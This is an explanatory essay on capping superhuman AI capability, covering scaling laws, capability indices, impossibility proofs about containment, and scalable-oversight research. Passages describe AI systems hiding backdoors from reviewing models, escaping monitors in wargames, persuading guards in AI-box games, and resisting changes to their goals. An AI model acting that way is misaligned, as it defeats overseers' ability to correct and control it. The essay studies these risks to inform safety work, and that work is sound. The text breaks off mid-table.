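# Setting limits on superhuman AI capability and judging whether they will hold

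## What a capability limit is and how AI systems gain capability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligent systems may become relative to people. Under the proposal, a developer would pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to keep people in charge. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be set and who would check it.

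A capability limit is a level of AI ability, or of a proxy for it, that developers must not exceed, or may exceed only with stated safeguards. Limits often come with capability thresholds, stated levels at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. "Superhuman" means better than the best people at a given task. A superintelligence would be superhuman at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Human ability is probably not a natural stopping point for machines. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue this from the board game Go, where programs went within a year from losing every match against the weakest professionals to winning every match against the strongest. Go suits their argument because a program can play itself millions of times and always learn who won, while most human work has no such clear measure of success. Mathematics comes closer, because software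 can check a formal proof, and AI has made great progress there too. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for generations one of the most famous open problems in the field.

### Origins of the idea

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying worry in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This requires designers to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. AI developers now speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable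 AI systems, which then do the same. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that by October 2026 both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had published accounts of their progress towards it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the possible responses into capability control, which restricts what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants so that it would not do harm even if it could. Capability limits are a form of capability control, and two of Bostrom's methods resemble current proposals. "Stunting" means holding down a system's intelligence or its access to information. "Tripwires" are tests that shut a system down when it shows signs of dangerous ability or conduct, which is roughly how a capability threshold works. Bostrom warned that a system stunted too little may still be clever enough to find a way to become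 cleverer, while one stunted too much is ordinary software and not worth building. He thought capability control could only be a temporary measure until somebody solved the problem of motivation.

### Where capability comes from

Modern AI systems get their abilities from several places, and a limit on one of them leaves the rest free to grow.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed a neural network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, and regards most other techniques as ways to harness the resulting intelligence. The equivalence goes back to Claude Shannon's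 information theory. A token to which the predictor gives probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits to store, so a better predictor can store the text in less space.

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has seen "I" gives probability 0.05 to "really". After "I really" it gives 0.40 to "like", and after "I really like" it gives 0.05 to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

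(2.996 + 0.916 + 2.996) / 3 = 2.303

Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that number gives the perplexity, here 10, meaning the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A second model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 and matched the first on every other token would have a loss of 2.07 and a perplexity of about 8.

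Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more parameters and more text. The standard formula, a scaling law, comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect predictor, because a writer can often choose among several reasonable words. A/N^a is the extra error from limited model size, and B/D^b the extra error from limited data. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers find by fitting the curve, and they change with the data and the training recipe. The DeepMind team found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that gives 1.69 + 0.083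 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Doubling the parameters would shrink the middle term by a fifth and the whole loss by less than 1%. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training this model took about 6 × 10²³ operations.

The formula predicts loss, not whether a model can write working software or find a security hole. Loss is also an average over all tokens, most of them easy, so the few that determine whether a proof or program is correct barely affect it. Researchers disagree about how far they can forecast emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. Raschka also stresses that loss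 measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it striking how well the two still correlate.

Post-training turns the text predictor into a useful system. Its main method is reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants during post-training, which has no effect on pretraining loss. Its effect on capability can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a capability index of the kind explained below. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes OpenAI's progress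 from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and reasoning. That claim concerns only the progress made in those years, and post-training still relied on the knowledge that pretraining had supplied. Pretraining has since picked up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026.

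A finished model can also do more if it gets more computation while answering, which researchers call inference compute. Reasoning models such as o3 work through a problem at length before they reply. The research group Epoch AI therefore lists many of its scores with the setting that produced them, such as "Claude Opus 4.5 (32k thinking)", where 32k is the number of tokens allowed for reasoning. A model can also use inference compute to attempt a task many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 5% success rate and 50 attempts, the chance is 92%. Repeated attempts help only if somebody or something can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a password but hard for a business strategy.

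Tools also add capability. A model by itself produces text, but a program around it, known as a scaffold or harness, lets it run code, search files and act on the results in a loop. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes how its staff prepare a model for testing. They try it on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, then run the real test six times per task. Researchers call such work elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and further training to bring out the ability a model already has. Testers who do this carelessly will underestimate the model.

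A company that has trained a model can copy it at almost no cost and run as many copies as its chips allow. Copies help most when work splits into independent pieces. METR contrasts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which many workers could divide among themselves, with debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next fault. If a tenth of a job has to be done step by step, no number of equally fast copies can finish the whole job more than ten times faster than one copy could.

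### How researchers measure capability

The usual measuring tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Benchmarks wear out, because once the leading models all score near 100% the test cannot tell them apart. A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which Epoch AI used 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. Its method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the item response theory that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

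1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together, from benchmark scores alone.

The same gain on the index can raise scores by different amounts on two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Epoch AI's ranking puts the first version of GPT-4o at 128 and o3 at 147. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, 0.21 compared with 0.08. For the gain from GPT-4o to o3, the formula predicts a rise from about 3% to 57% on ARC-AGI and from about 20% to 53% on WeirdML.

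The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150, and no point on the scale marks human ability. A limit of 170 would therefore mean only "as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet". A model also gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%, so a system too capable for the available tests would have no score until someone wrote harder ones. Within its range, the index is useful for tracking trends. The best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the turn to reinforcement learning. The timing is weak evidence that these caused the faster growth, but it is consistent with the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

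A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks and times them. It then fits a curve to the model's chance of success against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for five hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved around a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

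The tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and METR warns that horizons in other kinds of work may differ by several orders of magnitude. The estimates are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks left. Nobody could have said whether this model exceeded a 24-hour cap. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new results from a suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons were doubling every 3.6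 months, which is about tenfold a year.

### Five kinds of limit

A limit on inputs restricts what goes into a system. Developers might agree to cap training compute, and Newton mentions restrictions on how much computation a system has available and how many copies of itself it may run. Outsiders can in principle count chips and operations without testing a model. But training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces more capable systems each year.

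A limit on pretraining loss accounts for more efficient training methods, because they lower the loss a model reaches with any given amount of compute. In Kaplan's summary of Pachocki's idea, each company would promise not to cross a limit based on loss and other measurements until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss alone doesn't measure the capability a company adds after pretraining.

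Limits on measured abilities apply to the finished system's score on an index, its time horizon, or its performance on tests of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which most of its leading rivals have copied in some form, ties the training and release of more powerful models to the abilities they develop. This kind of limit comes closest to restricting what people fear, but how reliable it is depends on how well testers elicit the system's abilities.

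OpenAI's proposal concerns the capability gap, the difference in ability between a system and those who oversee it. A limit on this gap allows the system to become more capable as people do, as Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said. But the developer then has to measure people and machines on a common scale, which neither the ECI nor the time horizon provides. Ability also varies widely across tasks. Faisal reports that the models that finish a week's worth of software work fell short of people on tasks that call for judgement. The gap also differs greatly depending on whether the system is compared with the best specialist in the world or with the employee who reads its logs.

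The last kind of limit slows improvement without capping the level of ability that systems can eventually reach. It gives overseers time to learn about each system before the next one arrives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and Landymore reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 9% in 14 days.

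### Prediction, compliance and control

Arguments about limits often conflate three questions. The first is whether anyone can predict capability gains. Scaling laws forecast a planned model's loss, which Kaplan regards as a good guide to the model's strength after pretraining, but particular dangerous abilities are harder to forecast. The second is whether developers can keep to a limit while rivals compete with them and methods improve. Newton judged in October 2026 that the necessary means of enforcement did not yet exist and that no single company or country could supply them. The third is whether people would remain in control if everyone kept to the limit.

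Any of these can hold without the others. A company might forecast its next model's abilities exactly and build it anyway. All developers might respect a cap that still allows systems no overseer could cope with. They might also respect a cap on pretraining loss while reinforcement learning makes their systems too capable for humans to supervise. Developers who cannot predict what the next model will do could still advance safely in small steps, testing after each one, provided that no single step leads from a system they can control to one they cannot.

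## What can be guaranteed in advance about a more intelligent system

A developer advancing in small steps would like to know, before each step, that the next system will be safe. Several researchers argue that this is impossible when the system is more intelligent than its makers. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible". It can mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or merely "I can't see any way to do that." Most of the arguments below are presented as mathematical proofs, so their conclusions depend heavily on the axioms.

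### The argument from the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, one could write a second program, P, that runs H on P itself, then runs for ever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". Either output would be wrong about P, so H cannot exist.

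Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to AI safety. They imagine a checker, Harm(R, D), that takes a program R and its input D, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running R on D would harm people. A containment system would run only what passes the check. The proof that no such checker exists goes as follows:

1. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then calls a routine that harms people.
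2. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops on I.
3. Give HaltHarm to the checker. Its answer about harm also tells you whether T stops.
4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which contradicts Turing's proof.

No general procedure can determine from a program's code whether the program will cause harm. Henry Rice showed in 1953 that the same is true of any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that superintelligence is such a property. By the same reasoning, no general procedure could determine from a program's code whether it exceeds a capability limit.

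The paper extends its result from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* quotes Iyad Rahwan, a coauthor, as saying that the result "makes the containment algorithm unusable". The paper is milder, allowing that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. It also notes that people run billions of programs every day without proof that none of them will start a nuclear war. Rahwan and his coauthors doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but they grant that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

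### Proving things about one program

The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but developers only need to check the programs they build. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also design a program to be easy to check.

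One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. A busy beaver is the Turing machine (a very simple abstract computer) that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all those with a given number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, the five-state case was still open because nobody had been able to prove that about 40 machines would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining machines and confirmed that a machine found in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. But this took decades of work on machines far simpler than any AI model, so it gives little reason to expect a proof about a large neural network soon.

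CSER also replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now, when AI agents routinely write and run code. A better reply is that operating systems also run arbitrary programs, and people have still proved that some of them have certain properties. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification says. Later proofs showed that it can stop programs from changing one another's memory without permission, whatever those programs are. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the kernel can restrict programs without predicting what they will do. The proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and a very capable adversary would look for places where it does not.

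Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that guarantees should come from a system's architecture. If developers start with components that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build an unlimited number of systems with that property. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation per answer, so it always stops, and one could in principle test it on every possible input. This is infeasible in practice because a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5000 forms.

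Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A "judge" function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default that it accepts, so the whole system satisfies the judge by construction. Their example is an image classifier that should report its confidence that a picture shows a cat. A last step forces the number to lie between 0 and 1, whatever the network computed. The guarantee can fail if the model runs in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge may never receive a final output. Capping the number of steps fixes this. Writing the judge is harder. One line of code can check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write a function that recognises every harmful business plan.

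### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one can in principle check a single, fixed, finite system, even if the work is unmanageable. But he argues that a safety certificate stops being valid when the system modifies itself. He describes self-modification as a rule Φ that turns the code of one version, x, into the code of the next, Φ(x). If Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can correctly determine for every x whether the change preserves the program's safety status. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, here to the property of keeping that status under Φ. He argues that using a second AI as supervisor does not solve the problem, because a supervisor able to check everything would itself need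 checking. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, though he adds that self-modifying systems are not necessarily unsafe.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem. A question with no general solution can still have provable answers in particular cases, and the theorem does not cover rules that never make a safe program unsafe. For example, a system could rewrite itself freely behind a fixed wrapper that stops each run after a set time and forces the output into a permitted range. Each version might compute something new, but every version would stop on time and stay within the range. Gumbau Mezquita would count the wrapper as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair, but many developers would accept it. The guarantee depends on whether people can prevent the system from changing or bypassing the wrapper.

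### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that science-fiction authors had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not extrapolate beyond the arrival of minds greater than their own. The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well as it did, so its programmers had to give up knowing its moves in advance. But *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, observes that people become more certain of the final result as they become more confident in a chess program's strength, even while they become less certain of its next move.

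Suppose a spectator gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a 5% probability. The spectator would make the same forecast for a player who picks moves by rolling a 20-sided die, but would expect Deep Blue to win and the die-roller to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a strong move the spectator missed, while a surprising move by the die-roller is probably a blunder. An observer who knows a system's goal and how competently it pursues that goal can therefore predict something about the outcome that forecasts of single moves leave out.

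This helps only if the observer is right about the system's aim. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had written the procedure it used to score positions. Developers of language models shape behaviour through training and cannot identify a model's goal by inspecting its finished weights. If they have misjudged the goal, greater capability makes their prediction of the outcome worse, because the system will be better at bringing about something else.

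The chess example also relies on the program being unable to act outside the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but does know that it will not upset the board. The novice can be sure of this because the program has no arm, and would be just as sure if the program were ten times stronger. Developers can get similar assurances by withholding tools, network access and accounts, but they lose some of these assurances with each permission they grant.

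Vinge thought confinement impractical. He imagined a prisoner locked at home, with limited access to data, whose jailers think a million times more slowly. He was sure that the prisoner would find a way out over years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, a week for the jailers is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge called an advantage of speed alone "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would mean better thinking, and he doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach human insight, however fast it ran. His conclusion about the prisoner depends on the house having a way out, because extra thinking time can't reveal a flaw that doesn't exist. Real containers, however, usually have several flaws, including the person on guard.

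### Claims that control is impossible

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's point into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof rules out predicting every decision unaided, but not predicting that a system will refuse a certain kind of request, or running a copy of the system to see what it does. Yampolskiy acknowledges that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. He also cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes too complex to predict in detail become predictable when described more coarsely. He concludes that AI can be made safer but never 100% safe.

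His later paper on controllability makes a broader claim. Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car responds to "Please stop the car!":

- Under explicit control it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, having judged that a workout would do them good.

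In his view, explicit control fails because a machine given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or not. Delegated control leaves people with no control, and the two types between these trade safety against control without guaranteeing either.

The paradox of the order "Disobey!" applies equally to a soldier or a simple voice assistant, so it reveals nothing about intelligence. Almost anybody would be satisfied with a machine that ignored this one order and followed all the sensible ones. Yampolskiy's conclusion depends much more on premises he states openly. He analyses only the worst case, a superintelligence that recursively improves itself. He asks for 100% certainty. And he holds that where human existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety." Someone who would rather face a 1% risk of catastrophe than a 50% risk will reject that last premise. Yampolskiy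 also accepts that a static tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, and that people could sacrifice some capability for some control and get a very beneficial system that poses only limited risk, which is close to the argument for a capability limit.

He also argues from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and animals, that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model it. He relies on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's proof that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the thing it regulates. But the theorem concerns optimal regulators. A circuit breaker, for example, helps prevent house fires by tracking only the current that appliances draw.

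Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, claims that control is impossible in every possible world. The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that whoever limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. Rudnick admits that the equivalent premise is false for lesser minds. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, for example, makes an infected ant climb, bite into a leaf and stay there while the fungus grows out of its body. He replies that superintelligence may lie beyond a threshold where such methods stop working, and compares controlling it to playing chess against AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that no human can beat in a fair game. But he grants that a person might beat AlphaZero with days to think about each move while it had minutes, or with help from a stronger computer. Developers have no reason to compete on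 equal terms either, since they choose the hardware, the running time and the programs that monitor the system.

Rudnick's evidence about guards is more troubling. In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played a boxed AI, communicating only by text, and both times persuaded the player guarding him to let him out, although the guard would have earned $10 by refusing. The games suggest that a container is weaker if a person can open it, though two informal games prove little about superintelligence.

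Rudnick also considers whether people could give an early, weaker system a goal that its later versions would preserve. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue that a system would resist changing its own goals, much as Gandhi would have refused to press a button that made him want to kill. Rudnick classes this as insignificant control, because people could not steer the system afterwards as they pleased. It might still be enough for safety if they got the goal right the first time.

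### Ceilings on any intelligence

These arguments mostly treat a superintelligence as close to unlimited. Some limits come from the world, however, and apply to every mind in it.

The clearest is chaos, which Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, define as exponential growth of uncertainty over time. Weather simulations beat historical averages for about ten days and then do worse than them. Heninger (2023) works through a simpler case, a ball bouncing among three disks on a flat, frictionless board. According to AI Impacts, the research group that published the analysis, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After *n* bounces, an initial uncertainty *u* has grown to

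*u* × 5^*n*

An atom-sized error in measuring a pinball's initial position grows as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Predicting each further bounce would require a measurement five times finer, and no one can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom, so more intelligence does not help.

Even here, the physical limit of 12 bounces is well above what people can predict unaided. An atom is about a tenth of a nanometre across, and an error of that size, growing fivefold at each bounce, reaches about 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. Somebody who could place the ball to within a millimetre by eye would lose track of it after two.

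Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over long periods. They say that how far chaos in neurons affects behaviour is an unsolved question. A superintelligence might not need long-range predictions if it can respond to feedback. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system on a regular path. A persuasive AI could similarly watch a person's reactions and adjust its approach. Overseers can use feedback too, as long as they can observe and act quickly enough.

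Noise sets another limit. When measurement errors are random and independent, averaging 100 measurements makes the result only ten times more precise. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the measurements share.

Some problems have definite answers that take too much computation to find, but a machine can still do much better than people at them. Gumbau Mezquita puts the number of chess positions at around 10^44. A machine that examined a billion billion of them every second would need more than 200 million times the age of the universe to finish, so no physical computer can achieve perfect play by exhaustive search. Yet Deep Blue examined only about 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion. Delivery companies likewise plan good routes without finding the shortest one.

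Experiments also take time. Learning whether a treatment prevents deaths over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. If experiments account for 80% of a project's duration, even instantaneous thinking would shorten the project by only a fifth. Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed or let researchers run more of them at once, so this limit affects how quickly discoveries are made more than what can eventually be discovered. It also applies to AI research, because training a large model is an experiment that can take months.

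In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) asks how close human experts are to such ceilings. Experts develop skill where the world has stable regularities and they get quick, clear feedback, which is why weather forecasters and chess masters perform well while stockbrokers and parole officers do not. Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took this as a sign that the task was impossible.

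For shorter horizons, though, Tetlock's later forecasting tournament showed that predictions could be much improved. It used the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened scores 2(1 − *p*)², so always answering 50% scores 0.5. In the first year the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to always giving about 81% to the right answer. The questions changed between years, so not all of that improvement was due to skill. But the superforecasters also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did at 100 days, and they beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. If people with no special expertise could outdo the professionals by this much,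 the professionals were not close to the best possible accuracy. Sotala concludes that the limits to prediction are real but do little to limit what AI could do.

### Superiority that people can follow

A machine can surpass people and still be intelligible to them. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, but strong players can follow its games and have learned from them. Commentators first suspected that the 37th move its predecessor AlphaGo played in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol was a mistake, but players later understood the idea behind it.

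For chess endgames with only a few pieces left, computers have worked backwards from checkmate through every position and stored the best move for each. Some of the forced wins in these tables last hundreds of moves. Grandmasters cannot explain why most of those moves are right, and there may be no explanation shorter than the table itself.

When reviewers can understand a more intelligent system's work, they can follow the reasons for a plan before anyone carries it out. Otherwise they have to judge the plan by its results. That works for a chess endgame, but much less well for a medical treatment whose side effects might take 20 years to appear.

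Nobody knows whether people could typically understand how a superintelligence outperforms them. One reason to expect that they could is that the endgame tables came from exhaustive search, which is impossible in a domain as large as biology or politics. A system would have to rely on general patterns there, and people can often learn patterns they could not have found themselves. A 16th-century scholar could probably have learned how a nuclear bomb works, given good textbooks and enough time. But the useful patterns might involve too many interacting parts for a person to hold in mind, and the scholar would also need a willing teacher. The real world also has no fixed list of legal moves. A program playing chess on an actual computer might win by exploiting a software bug, which an overseer studying only the board would not foresee.

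## How far ahead of its overseers a system can be and still be controlled

When nobody can prove in advance that a system is safe, developers have to watch what it does and correct it. This sometimes fails, presumably more often the further the system is ahead of its overseers. Anyone limiting this capability gap therefore needs to know how the failure rate depends on it. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.

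### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They had many models play each other in both roles and gave each model two Elo ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

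1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard wins 50% of games when the ratings are equal, about 9% when its rating is 400 points lower, and 1% when it is 800 points lower.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. For general ability the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then proposed that skill at any game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level g₁ a model cannot really play, and getting slightly cleverer doesn't help. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line:

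game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here g is general ability, E₁ is the rating of a model that cannot play, and α is the slope, the points of game skill gained per point of general ability. Above g₂ the line is flat again because the model already plays as well as the game allows. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are.

Guards and Houdinis can gain skill at different rates as their general ability rises. If Houdinis gain more from each point of general ability than Guards do, oversight gets harder as both sides improve, even if a limit keeps the gap in general ability the same.

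Engels and colleagues first checked the three-stage curve on a version of Nim. Two players take turns raising a count by between one and four, and whoever says "21" wins. The perfect strategy is to say 1, 6, 11 and 16, because whatever the opponent adds to one of these numbers, you can reach the next. The researchers explained the rules to language models, asked each to write a program that plays, and ran the programs against one another. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the perfect strategy. Some weaker models did not fit the curve, possibly because Chatbot Arena voters reward answers they like as well as intelligence.

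### Four oversight games

The next four games resemble real oversight more closely.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | What happens as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret killer by discussion and voting | Both sides improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster |
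| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping over five simulated months | Monitors improve, the escaping AI hardly changes |

Backdoor Code has the most worrying pattern, because greater capability helps Houdini more than it helps Guard. But the more capable Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Among programs that worked, Guards were just as likely to spot the fault when a more capable model had written it. If that continued, the Houdinis' extra gains would end once nearly all their programs worked.

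Wargames is the least realistic. A third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and Engels and colleagues point out that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

### Dividing the gap into steps

A developer can use a weak overseer to supervise a much stronger system through a series of intermediate models. A trusted model oversees one slightly more capable than itself, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

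An invented example shows what dividing the gap does. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that both sides' skill at the oversight game rises point for point with general ability. Let *a* be the overseer's advantage, meaning how many points better it would do than an equally capable opponent because the game favours it. If the gap at one step is *d*, the overseer succeeds at that step with probability

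1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

The table divides the 400 points equally among one to four steps.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step, a = 400 | Overall success, a = 400 | Overall success, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% | 9% |
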